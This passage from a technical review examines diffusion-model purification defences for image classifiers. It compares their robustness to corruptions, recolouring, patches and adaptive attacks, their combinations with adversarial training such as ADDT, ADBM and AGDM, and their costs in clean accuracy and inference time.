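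As in their main results, they attacked the purifier only with BPDA+EOT, so the comparison favours the purifier. The comparison also omits the obvious baseline, a classifier trained on $\ell_2$ attacks. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, switching from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_2$ training raised $\ell_2$ accuracy by 29 points and lowered $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by only about 10.

### Corruptions without an attacker

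Yoon and colleagues tested ADP on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. These corruptions aren't designed to fool a classifier, so the test measures how well a purifier copes with unfamiliar changes in general. The table gives accuracies in percent for some of the corruptions. TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

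| Corruption | Undefended | ADP, no initial noise | ADP, σ = 0.25 | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.94 | 91.43 | 84.87 | 79.17 |
| Impulse noise | 46.37 | 71.26 | 84.08 | 73.85 |
| Glass blur | 50.41 | 52.36 | 66.19 | 77.96 |
| Fog | 87.94 | 87.85 | 62.99 | 60.30 |
| Low contrast | 75.21 | 75.07 | 48.04 | 43.11 |
| Average of all 15 | 71.89 | 80.49 | 77.45 | 75.63 |

When ADP adds no initial noise, almost all of its gain comes from the three noise corruptions. Accuracy on each of the other 12 corruptions changes by less than two points. Training the network to remove Gaussian noise thus helps it remove noise but does little for most other corruptions.

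Adding initial noise helps with impulse noise and glass blur, but it lowers average accuracy by three points. Yoon and colleagues explain that the corruptions have no size limit, so the added noise doesn't reliably hide them. This accounts for the noise failing to help, but not for accuracy falling by 25 points on fog and 27 on low contrast. A likely reason is that both corruptions reduce the differences between light and dark, so the same amount of noise hides more of the picture. TRADES is also weak on these two.

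ADP handles corruptions best without initial noise, but this setting leaves it vulnerable to SPSA attacks. A classifier trained specifically to handle corruptions does better on them than ADP. Trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training image, a classifier averaged 88.78% accuracy.

### Colour changes and other natural-looking variation

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to image colours. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced an attack that exploits colour, ReColorAdv, which applies one function to the colours of the whole image so that, for example, similar reds all become slightly more orange. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier keeps 0.4% accuracy under this attack. Laidlaw and colleagues had included recolouring in their tests, but Nie and colleagues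 left it out of their comparison, so the table has no result for DiffPure against recolouring.

Added noise is of little use here, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the average redness of natural images varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, on the scale from −1 to 1. At $t^* = 0.125$, the noise in one pixel is about 0.43 relative to the image, but averaged over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image it is only about 0.013, so the image's overall redness remains easy to recover. In the earlier Gaussian model, 98% of a uniform shift in redness survives purification, and 87% survives even at $t^* = 0.3$. The denoiser preserves the shift because natural images vary in the same way.

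DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, which almost completely defeats DiffPure, uses similar smooth changes. *TARO* reports 90.10% accuracy under this attack on 64 images. However, the version tested includes a model trained on adversarial perturbations, and the paper gives no result under this attack for the version that uses only clean images.

### Images made to be misclassified

Some attackers don't perturb an existing image. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an unrestricted threat model, which covers any image that people and the classifier put in different classes. AdvDiff, an attack of this kind, generates new images with a diffusion model and steers the process so that the classifier gets the intended class wrong.

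Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, tested several purifiers against such images and proposed a new one. Their purifier first blurs the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, then rebuilds it in 15 steps with a super-resolution diffusion model, which is trained to restore detail to degraded images. The method is "gradient-free" because purification requires no gradient calculations. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent. For AdvDiff, the clean images are ones that the diffusion model generated without adversarial steering.

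| Test | DiffPure | Blur and super-resolution |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, CIFAR-10 | 95.42 / 21.56 | 96.80 / 33.97 |
| AdvDiff, ImageNet | 91.48 / 24.82 | 97.83 / 42.21 |
| DiffAttack (unrestricted), ImageNet | 68.22 / 59.15 | 75.28 / 65.51 |

The unrestricted DiffAttack starts from a real photograph and changes the diffusion model's internal representation of it. It is a different method from the one in *DiffAttack*, which targets purifiers. Under the unrestricted attack, DiffPure loses about nine points of accuracy and the new purifier about ten, so the new purifier's lead comes from its higher clean accuracy.

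Against AdvDiff, both purifiers lose more than half of their accuracy. Dai and colleagues explain that the attack generates its images with the same kind of diffusion model that purifiers use. Such images are already likely under that kind of model, so denoising has little to correct. The super-resolution model was trained for a different task, which may account for its advantage. Some of the errors may not be failures of purification, because steering the generation can produce an image that really resembles the wrong class, and a purifier shouldn't change that.

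The new purifier's results against ordinary attacks are less convincing. Dai and colleagues report 80.86% accuracy under PGD+EOT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the attacker's gradients skipped the blurring step. An attacker could restore the missing gradient, because blurring only computes averages, which are easy to differentiate, yet they present the blocked gradients as an advantage of the design. A fine-tuned version raised accuracy under AdvDiff to 37.66% on CIFAR-10 and 43.09% on ImageNet, but its training included PGD and AutoAttack examples, so it no longer relies on clean data alone.

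Attackers can also use diffusion models to create other kinds of attacks. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes attacks that change a face's expression instead of adding pixel noise, and lists an image attack that reportedly remains effective against DiffPure.

### Patches

An adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker, changes a small area of the image as much as the attacker likes. This breaks the assumption that the perturbation is small compared with the added noise. *DIFFender* (2023) tried DiffPure on patches and found no noise level that worked. The patch remained at $t^*$ values of 0.15 and 0.5, while at 0.7 and 0.9 the image lost its overall structure. *DiffPAD* (2024) warns that purifiers designed for small changes across the whole image may fail against localised ones.

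*DIFFender*, a purifier designed specifically for patch attacks, uses this failure to find the patch. At a noise level of about 0.5, the diffusion model preserves the rest of the image but can hardly denoise the patch. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) describes how comparing several denoised versions reveals the affected area, which the same model then restores.

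The claim therefore holds in a limited form. A purifier trained on clean images doesn't depend on one measure of perturbation size, and it can resist several types of small perturbation that adversarial training on a single type does not cover. The evidence doesn't support extending the claim to unforeseen attacks. A fair test of the broader claim would fix every setting before anyone chose the attacks, include recolouring and patches, and report union accuracy.

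## Combining purification with adversarial training

Most purifiers learn only from clean images, so they don't use adversarial training, the main rival defence. A defender can combine the two by using attacked images to train the base classifier, the purifier, or a separate network that guides the purifier. Each option may weaken the original case for purification, which is that a defence trained without attacks isn't tied to any particular attack.

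### An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure

Nie and colleagues tried the simplest combination, keeping DiffPure's purifier but replacing its ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained adversarially and with extra images. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose for both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, with a larger gain for $\ell_2$. This may be because the adversarially trained classifier alone was already level with DiffPure under $\ell_2$ attacks, but almost three points behind it under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

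The experiment doesn't show whether combining the purifier with the adversarially trained classifier is better than using the classifier alone. AutoAttack tests that classifier well, but it overestimated DiffPure's robustness by more than 20 points. A stronger attack might lower the combination's accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks below the classifier's 68.56%, which would mean that adding the purifier reduces robustness.

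### AToP: training the purifier through a fixed classifier

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, kept the classifier fixed and trained the purifier on attacked images. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN) that fills in missing parts of an image and an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, rather than diffusion models. An image $x$ goes through a random transform $t$, the purifier $g$ and the classifier $f$ in turn. In the version with the best results, the transform adds Gaussian noise and blanks out about a quarter of the image in small patches, which the purifier must restore.

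The GAN purifier starts from a pretrained network, and fine-tuning minimises

$$L_{\text{gen}}(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\max_\delta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\; f(g(t(x+\delta)))\big)$$

where CE is the classification loss, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the GAN's original loss, which rewards realistic pictures close to the input. To find $\delta$ during training, Lin and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step in the direction of PGD. The "input" in $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the attacked image, so this term by itself would teach the purifier to rebuild the perturbation. Only the classification term opposes that, and it has little effect once the label is right.

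On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, fine-tuning raised the GAN purifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.57% to 72.85%, and the autoencoder's from 44.73% to 59.18%. In a test with a smaller classifier, the GAN purifier's clean accuracy also rose, from 84.18% to 90.04%, probably because the classification term trains the purifier to restore details that matter for the label. Placing an adversarially trained classifier after the fine-tuned purifier raised robust accuracy further but lowered clean accuracy. All of these purifiers are randomized, and AutoAttack has been a weak test of such purifiers, so the absolute figures may be too high.

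The method was too slow to use with diffusion models. Lin and colleagues needed 144 minutes to generate 1,000 images and fine-tune a diffusion purifier on them, compared with 62 seconds for the GAN.

### Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training

Liu and colleagues got around this cost by never running the full purifier during training. They had concluded that diffusion purifiers rely mostly on randomness, and wanted to train one that removes more of the perturbation. Their method, Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), does the following for each training image $x_0$:

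1. Draw a random diffusion step $t$ and start with a small random perturbation $\delta$.
2. Reshape $\delta$ so that its values look like Gaussian noise, and mix the result into the forward noise.
3. Estimate the clean image in one evaluation of the diffusion network, and pass the estimate to a frozen classifier.
4. Change $\delta$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. Repeat steps 2 to 4 five times, with fresh noise each time.
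5. Keep $\delta$ fixed and update the diffusion network to reconstruct $x_0$ from the noisy image.

The reshaping in step 2 works by rank. The program draws as many Gaussian numbers as $\delta$ has values, then gives the largest number to the position where $\delta$ is largest, the second largest to the next position, and so on. This preserves the pattern of which colour values go up and which go down, but discards the original sizes. With $\epsilon_\delta$ for the reshaped perturbation, the noisy image is

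$$x_t' = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\Big(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\epsilon + \lambda_t\,\epsilon_\delta\Big)$$

The weights keep the total amount of noise the same as in ordinary diffusion training. At step 100, the published settings give $\lambda_t \approx 0.09$, so less than 1% of the noise variance is adversarial.

ADDT reshapes the perturbations because a diffusion network learns to remove Gaussian noise. An $\ell_\infty$ attack changes many colour values by the maximum allowed amount, and training on such changes could damage the network's existing abilities. Liu and colleagues checked this with FID, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. The original network had an FID of 3.20, compared with 5.19 after ADDT and 13.61 after similar training without reshaping. The version without reshaping also used a different procedure and different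 weights for its perturbations, so the shape of the noise may not explain the whole difference.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent before and after ADDT. The CIFAR-10 rows are for DiffPure at 8/255, and the ImageNet rows are for a similar purifier at 4/255.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 20 steps, 10 runs averaged | 55.96 | 62.11 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs averaged | 48.93 | 55.76 |
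| CIFAR-10, corrected AutoAttack | 56.25 | 58.20 |
| ImageNet, PGD, 20 steps, 10 runs averaged | 46.92 | 48.02 |
| ImageNet, PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs averaged | 35.31 | 35.83 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset. The AutoAttack row uses a version that Liu and colleagues corrected, because the original counted an attack as successful after a single wrong label. The gain under AutoAttack is only two points, but it is nearly seven under the 200-step PGD attack, which was stronger against both versions of DiffPure. On ImageNet, the gain under the stronger attack is about five images out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that ADDT, like adversarial training, may need larger networks and more data at that scale.

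The CIFAR-10 gain seems to come from using the classifier in training. Fine-tuning a DDPM purifier on clean images left its robust accuracy at 47.27%, and using perturbations that targeted reconstruction error instead of the classifier gave 46.97%. With guidance from the classifier, robust accuracy reached 51.46%. The fine-tuned purifiers were also more robust when the attacker knew all the random draws, so the gain doesn't come only from hiding those draws from the attacker.

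A purifier trained with one classifier can protect others. Liu and colleagues trained the DDPM purifier with a WideResNet-28-10, then tested it with other classifiers. Robust accuracy was 46.09% with VGG-16 (an older convolutional network), 48.63% with a vision transformer and 52.54% with a larger WideResNet. Ordinary adversarial training would have to be repeated for each classifier.

### A bridge from attacked images to clean ones

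DiffPure assumes that noise makes attacked and clean images similar enough for ordinary denoising to work on both. Li and colleagues think this assumption often fails, so their Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model (ADBM) trains the network to start from a noised attacked image and finish at the clean one. Each image along the way combines part of the perturbation, Gaussian noise and the clean image:

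$$x_t = c_t\,\epsilon_a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0, \qquad c_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{1/\bar\alpha_t - 1}{1/\bar\alpha_T - 1}$$

where $\epsilon_a$ is the perturbation and $T$ is the step at which denoising starts. At $t = T$, $c_t$ equals $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, which is exactly how much of the perturbation a noised attacked image contains. At $t = 0$ it is zero. If $T$ is 100, about a quarter of the perturbation remains at step 50. Li and colleagues chose this particular schedule because it makes $\epsilon_a$ cancel out of the formula for a reverse step. The purifier never sees the perturbation separately from the image, so it could not use a formula that contained it.

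The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\epsilon + \frac{c_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_a - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big\|^2$$

so the network learns to treat the perturbation as part of the noise it must remove. Without $\epsilon_a$ this is the ordinary DDPM loss, which means that training can start from an existing diffusion model. It takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original did.

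Like ADDT, ADBM finds its perturbations through a one-step reconstruction and a frozen classifier, but it doesn't reshape them. It takes three PGD steps within the usual 8/255 limit and keeps the noise and the diffusion step fixed during the search to avoid averaging over many runs. Across three types of attack, ADBM averaged 53.5% accuracy and DiffPure 49.1%. When Li and colleagues removed the classifier, or let either the noise or the diffusion step vary during the search, ADBM's average fell to about 50%.

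They also prove that the expected squared distance between the purified and clean images is at most a constant times the training loss, at least when denoising takes a single step. This bound would guarantee perfect recovery only if the loss were zero, which is impossible because the noise destroys detail that no network can restore. The loss is also an average over the perturbations found in training, whereas an attacker looks for the ones the network handles worst.

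### A robust guide

*Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) introduces the adversarial guided diffusion model (AGDM), which leaves the diffusion model and the base classifier unchanged and adds a third network, a robust classifier $f_\phi$, to guide the denoising. Guidance towards the input can copy the perturbation, and guidance from an ordinary classifier can reinforce its mistakes. Using a robust classifier should reduce both problems.

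The guide trains on

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\phi(x),y\big) + 6\,\max_\delta D\big(f_\phi(x),\,f_\phi(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images, and the second penalises any change in the guide's output under attack, much as TRADES does. None of this requires running the diffusion model, so AGDM avoids the cost that ruled out AToP. During purification of an attacked image $x_a$, the mean of each reverse step moves from $\mu$ to

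$$\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\Big[\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t) - D\big(f_\phi(x_a),\,f_\phi(x_t)\big)\Big]$$

with $s$ for the strength of the guidance and $\Sigma$ for the variance of the step. The first term pulls the image towards class $y$, which has to be a predicted class because the defender doesn't know the true one. The second keeps the guide's output close to its output for the attacked image. If the guide is robust, that output is nearly the same as for the clean image, so little of the perturbation gets through. If the attack fools the guide, both terms can pull towards the wrong class.

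Under PGD+EOT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AGDM had 64.06% robust accuracy, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure and 55.82% for the eight-pass purifier, all with clean accuracy near 90%. The best adversarially trained classifier in the same comparison had 66.01% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy was 45.90% for AGDM and 38.71% for DiffPure, but AGDM's clean accuracy was almost three points lower, at 68.75%.

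It's hard to tell how much of this robustness comes from purification. The guide is itself a robust classifier, and it can change the image so that the base classifier repeats its prediction. Measuring the guide's accuracy under attack on its own would show how much the diffusion model adds. The attack's gradients also need checking, because earlier attacks on MimicDiffusion omitted the gradient through the guidance and greatly overstated its robustness.

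### Accuracy on attacks outside the training

Training a purifier on attacks could make it better against those attacks and worse against others. The table shows robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 without and with this training. For AGDM, the figures without it are those of DiffPure. The rows use different attacks and classifiers, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Method | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Other attacks |
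|---|---|---|
| AToP, GAN purifier | 59.57 → 72.85 | $\ell_2$ of 0.5: 63.69 → 80.47 |
| ADDT, DiffPure | 55.96 → 62.11 | $\ell_2$ of 0.5: 75.78 → 76.66 |
| ADDT, DDPM, no reshaping | 47.27 → 52.64 | $\ell_2$ of 0.5: 69.34 → 68.55 |
| ADBM | 42.2 → 47.7 | $\ell_1$ of 12: 44.3 → 49.6; $\ell_2$ of 1: 60.8 → 63.3 |
| AGDM | 70.0 → 78.1 | $\ell_2$ of 1: 70.9 → 79.6; StAdv: 55.0 → 59.4 |

An $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of the changes to colour values, which favours large changes to a few pixels. Li and colleagues trained ADBM only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but its accuracy improved about as much against $\ell_1$ attacks as against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The strongest adversarially trained model they compared it with had 70.72% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, far above ADBM, but only 8.48% against $\ell_1$ attacks and 28.98% against $\ell_2$ attacks. A purifier trained on one type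 of attack seems to keep most of its robustness to other types, perhaps because it still adds noise and then removes it.

Only ADDT without reshaping lost accuracy on another attack, and the loss of 0.8 points is within sampling error. But with both DDPM and DDIM purifiers, Liu and colleagues found that training on raw $\ell_\infty$ perturbations gave more robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and less to $\ell_2$ attacks than training on reshaped ones. So some specialisation occurs, and reshaping appears to limit it.

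These tests cover a narrow range of unfamiliar attacks. Most of the attacks still cap the changes to colour values, and none recolours the image, although diffusion purifiers are known to be weak against recolouring. Li and colleagues also tried patch-like attacks and attacks made with diffusion models. They report that ADBM did better than DiffPure against these, but the attackers had no access to the purifier.

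Later work often offers versions with and without attack training. Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, trained one network on pairs of attacked and clean images. For an attacked image $x_a$ and its original $x$, the network $v$ learns the direction from one to the other:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(x_t,t) - (x - x_a)\big\|^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,x_a + t\,x$$

This version of FlowPure adds no noise. It did best when the attacker ignored the purifier, and it lost no clean accuracy. Against DiffHammer, which attacks the whole system, every purifier in the comparison lost much of its robustness. The best was a second version of FlowPure, trained on Gaussian noise and no attacks, which beat ADBM and the others. The two FlowPure versions also differ in randomness, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training on attacks, but it suggests that training on one attack helps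 less once the attacker can adapt.

Other successors use adversarial training to build faster purifiers. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) trains a single-step purifier on a mixture of Gaussian and adversarial noise, and *DBLP* (2025) builds a similarly fast model that incorporates a bridge from adversarial noise to clean images.

*TARO* keeps the attack knowledge in a separate part. Its general form looks for the image $x$ that minimises

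$$-\log p_\phi(x_a\mid x) + \lambda\,R(x)$$

where $R$ comes from a diffusion model trained on clean images, and $p_\phi$ describes how likely an attack is to turn $x$ into $x_a$. An earlier purifier by the same researchers, AAOpt, learned $p_\phi$ from generated attacks. They now acknowledge that this ties the defence to the attacks used in training, so TARO also works without $p_\phi$. They report that adding it back improves robustness further, and that the version without it has more trouble with $\ell_2$ attacks than with $\ell_\infty$ ones.

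## Lost clean accuracy and slower inference

A purifier has to process every input, because the defender doesn't know which ones an attacker has altered. Most of its errors and delays therefore affect unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 classifier mislabels about 5% of clean images without a purifier and between 11% and 16% with one of the purifiers in the table.

| Data | Purifier | Classifier alone (%) | With purifier (%) |
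|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Langevin sampling | 95.30 | 84.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | ADP | about 95 | 86.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure, $t^* = 0.1$ | about 95 | 89.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure, DDPM version | 95.12 | 85.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | DiffPure, DDPM version | 76.66 | 57.52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | DiffPure, DDPM version | 71.37 | 57.13 |
| ImageNet | DiffPure | 80.55 | 75.77 |

Liu and colleagues measured the DDPM version, which follows DiffPure's procedure with a smaller network. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. The ImageNet figures come from *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* and are for a ResNet-50. Nie and colleagues reported only 67.79% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, probably because they used older weights, which score about 76% without a purifier.

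Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with adversarially trained classifiers under $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, and those classifiers had clean accuracies between 85% and 92%.

### Resampled detail and changed classes

Even perfect denoising changes the class of some clean images, because many clean images fit the same noisy one. Suppose a share $p_k$ of them, weighted by probability, belongs to class $k$. The original image's class follows these probabilities. So does the class of the purified image, because the reverse process draws at random from the same set. The two classes differ with probability

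$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

If a noisy image is 90% likely to show a cat and 10% likely to show a dog, random resampling changes the class 18% of the time. Always choosing the likelier class would be wrong only 10% of the time. Random resampling can thus nearly double the errors that the noise makes unavoidable, but never more than double them.

A deterministic reverse process avoids some of these extra errors. Liu and colleagues' DDIM version, which adds no noise while denoising, had higher clean accuracy than the DDPM version, at 88.38% on CIFAR-10 and 63.28% on CIFAR-100, but lower robust accuracy on both datasets.

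The purifier can also keep the class but redraw details that the classifier relies on. This should matter most when classes look alike. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for maple, oak and willow trees, whereas most CIFAR-10 classes are as different as ships and frogs. The DDPM version loses 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on CIFAR-100. Part of the larger loss may come from the diffusion model, which Liu and colleagues adapted from a CIFAR-10 model instead of training it from scratch.

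The loss of clean accuracy depends less on the number of classes than on how different they look. *LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) lost almost no clean accuracy on photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign, but about four percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Traffic signs have bold shapes and colours, which survive noise well.

Preserving more detail usually preserves more of the perturbation too. Lowering DiffPure's $t^*$ from 0.1 to 0.075 raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 91.03%, but accuracy under BPDA+EOT fell from 81.40% to 77.43%. Nie and colleagues also tested NVAE, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image, as a purifier for portraits. With NVAE, clean accuracy at detecting glasses was 99.43% and robust accuracy was zero.

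### Seconds per image

Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure on single images with an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. The table gives seconds per image, including classification.

| Data | Classifier alone | $t^* = 0.05$ | $t^* = 0.1$ | $t^* = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.055 | 5.12 | 10.56 | 15.36 |
| ImageNet | 0.062 | 5.58 | 11.13 | 17.14 |

At $t^* = 0.1$, the system takes about 190 times as long as the CIFAR-10 classifier alone. Each step needs one network evaluation, which takes about a tenth of a second, and the steps run one after another, so the time grows linearly with $t^*$. Nie and colleagues accept that this rules out real-time use. Newer hardware reduces the time somewhat. On an H100, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds for 100 steps on an ImageNet image.

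The times for the two datasets are nearly equal, although the ImageNet purifier handles 64 times as many pixels. Small images therefore probably leave much of the processor idle, so purifying many at once would take less time per image.

Hill and colleagues' Langevin purifier took 13 seconds to run 1,500 steps on a batch of 100 images, or 0.13 seconds per image, using an RTX 2070 Super, a consumer graphics card. This speed depends on their small network, since sampling from the larger energy-based models IGEBM and JEM is 20 to 30 times slower.

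But the defence they evaluated averages 150 chains per image, which at the same rate takes about 20 seconds per prediction. Averaging over $H$ runs of $K$ steps requires $H \times K$ network evaluations. A defender with enough processors can run the chains in parallel and avoid most of the extra delay, but the total computation stays the same. Purifiers that make several passes in sequence, each starting from the previous result, can't save time this way. On the H100, the eight-pass purifier of Lee and Kim took 46.98 seconds per ImageNet image.

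### Why an expensive attack is still a threat

A slow purifier also slows down anyone who attacks it. Liu and colleagues spent about seven days on eight RTX 4090 cards attacking 1,024 ImageNet images, using 200 steps and averaging over 20 runs. They argue that larger images can greatly increase the computation an attacker needs. However, their attack took the equivalent of about 80 minutes per image on one card, and a real attacker may need only one image.

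*Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purification by image compression, also tested attacks on a diffusion purifier. An attack that needed little compute, using a separate network as a stand-in for the purifier's gradient, left accuracy at 69% on 100 images. The study then used PGD to attack a weaker nine-step version of the purifier, starting with 64 correctly classified images. On average, 28.1% of them were still classified correctly during the second half of the attack. This attack took two days on two A100 processors, or about an hour and a half of processor time per image.

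With averaging, attacking an image can take only four or five times as much computation as classifying it. Hill and colleagues' BPDA+EOT attack took two and a half days on four GPUs for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or about 86 seconds of GPU time per image. They state that robustness doesn't depend on either side's computing resources. A perturbation that fools the system exists whether or not anyone currently has the computing power to find it.

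### Skipping steps

The simplest way to speed up a diffusion purifier is to denoise in fewer, longer steps. With five network evaluations, the image goes from noise level 100 to 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0. Liu and colleagues tested this against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 that averaged each gradient over ten runs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Evaluations | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | DDIM, CIFAR-10 | DDPM, CIFAR-100 | DDIM, CIFAR-100 |
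|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.51 / 21.78 | 89.65 / 42.19 | 17.29 / 3.71 | 62.11 / 15.43 |
| 10 | 73.34 / 36.72 | 88.96 / 43.16 | 34.08 / 10.55 | 62.21 / 15.33 |
| 20 | 81.45 / 45.21 | 87.89 / 41.70 | 48.05 / 17.68 | 63.67 / 15.62 |
| 50 | 85.54 / 46.78 | 88.96 / 42.48 | 55.57 / 20.02 | 62.40 / 16.31 |
| 100 | 85.94 / 47.27 | 88.38 / 42.19 | 57.52 / 20.41 | 63.28 / 15.23 |

The DDPM version gets much worse below 20 evaluations, while the DDIM version does as well with five as with 100. Liu and colleagues suggest that DDPM loses robustness because taking fewer steps means adding noise fewer times. They also note that DDPM generates poorer images when it skips steps.

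Poorer images probably explain most of the drop. With five evaluations, the DDPM version mislabels half of the clean CIFAR-10 images, which leaves far fewer correct labels for an attack to change. Its robust accuracy is 44% of its clean accuracy, compared with 55% at 100 evaluations.

The random sampler may lose accuracy because it adds too much noise at each long step. Liu and colleagues write the DDPM step with added noise of variance $\beta_t$, which works well for short steps. If the same rule applies to a jump from level 40 to level 20, the image ends up with noise of standard deviation 0.125, rather than the 0.077 the network was trained to handle at that level. The last step then removes too little noise, and the classifier receives a grainy image. A smaller variance for long steps would correct this, and the sampler might then keep its accuracy with fewer evaluations.

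Fine-tuning with ADDT, Liu and colleagues' adversarial training method, partly recovers the accuracy lost in the five-step version. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 49.51% to 59.96% and robust accuracy from 21.78% to 30.27%.

With DDIM, a purifier can run 20 times faster without losing measured robustness. At the V100 rate of a tenth of a second per evaluation, five steps would take about half a second. But DDIM depends heavily on keeping its forward noise secret, and it is already less robust than DDPM. Under a longer attack, with 200 steps and 20 averaged runs, DDIM had 36.23% robust accuracy, compared with 41.02% for DDPM.

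NADD, Nguyen and colleagues' purifier, also needs fewer steps because it uses the newer EDM diffusion design. It purifies an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds with 29 steps. The claimed 47-fold speedup is relative to the eight-pass purifier, though the published times give a ratio closer to 43. NADD is about four times faster than DiffPure on the same processor. Its accuracy of almost 60% under PGD+EOT on CIFAR-10 suggests that a purifier doesn't need 100 steps to be moderately robust.

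### Consistency distillation

A diffusion model can also teach another network to do all the denoising in one evaluation. Following the deterministic reverse process from a noisy image traces a path to a clean one. A consistency model $f_\theta$ learns to give the same output from every point on that path:

$$f_\theta(z_t, t) = f_\theta(z_{t'}, t')$$

During training, the original diffusion model moves a noisy example a short way along the path to a clean image. The new network learns to give matching outputs for the points before and after this move, and those outputs should be the clean image at the end of the path.

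One Step Control Purification (OSCP), the method in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, applies this to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on a compressed version $z$ of each picture. Training adds an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ to the usual noise $\varepsilon$,

$$z_t^* = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\varepsilon + \delta)$$

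so the network learns to remove both. During purification, a map of the input's edges helps it to preserve shapes. In a test on 500 images, adding the edge map to the basic one-step model raised clean accuracy from 75.0% to 77.0%.

OSCP takes about 0.1 seconds for an ImageNet picture, compared with about 11 seconds for DiffPure on the same processor. For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it takes half a second, while DiffPure takes about 145 seconds with 100 steps. OSCP's time doesn't depend on the noise level, but raising the level from step 20 to step 250 lowered clean accuracy from 81.2% to 76.6%.

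With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, OSCP has 77.63% clean accuracy and a reported 74.19% under AutoAttack at 4/255. DiffPure scores 73.02% in the same test, far above the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues measured when AutoAttack used gradients through the purifier. The attack in the OSCP paper therefore almost certainly targeted the classifier alone. This makes the paper's comparison with adversarially trained classifiers misleading. Those classifiers scored below 60%, but they have no purifier, so the attack targeted their whole defence.

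A second test used Diff-PGD, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, with ten steps at 8/255.

| Classifier | DiffPure (%) | OSCP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Swin-B | 45.1 | 53.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.6 | 34.1 |

OSCP does better with all six classifiers tested, including these three. But this attack also looks weak, at least against the ResNet-50, because *DiffAttack* had reduced DiffPure with a ResNet-50 to 28.13% at half the perturbation limit. The OSCP evaluation didn't average gradients over several runs, on the grounds that a consistency model is deterministic. The network is deterministic, but OSCP first adds random noise to the compressed image. The experiments fixed the random seed, whereas a deployed system could draw new noise each time, and averaging would then strengthen the attack.

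These results don't show whether going from 100 random steps to one reduces robustness. A stronger test would be a 200-step attack that averages 20 runs per step, which requires 4,000 purifications. At 0.1 seconds each, these would take under seven minutes, plus the time for gradients, compared with almost 12 hours at DiffPure's 10.56 seconds.

*DBLP*, another distilled purifier from 2025, takes 0.2 seconds per image. It uses edge maps at several scales to restore detail lost by taking fewer steps. An attacker may be able to exploit these edge maps, since the purifier computes them from the attacked image.

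### LightPure on an embedded board

LightPure is designed for phones, drones and cars, though Khalili and colleagues tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board for embedded systems. The method adds noise once, then removes it in a single pass through a GAN's generator, which has about 46 million weights and takes up 174 megabytes.

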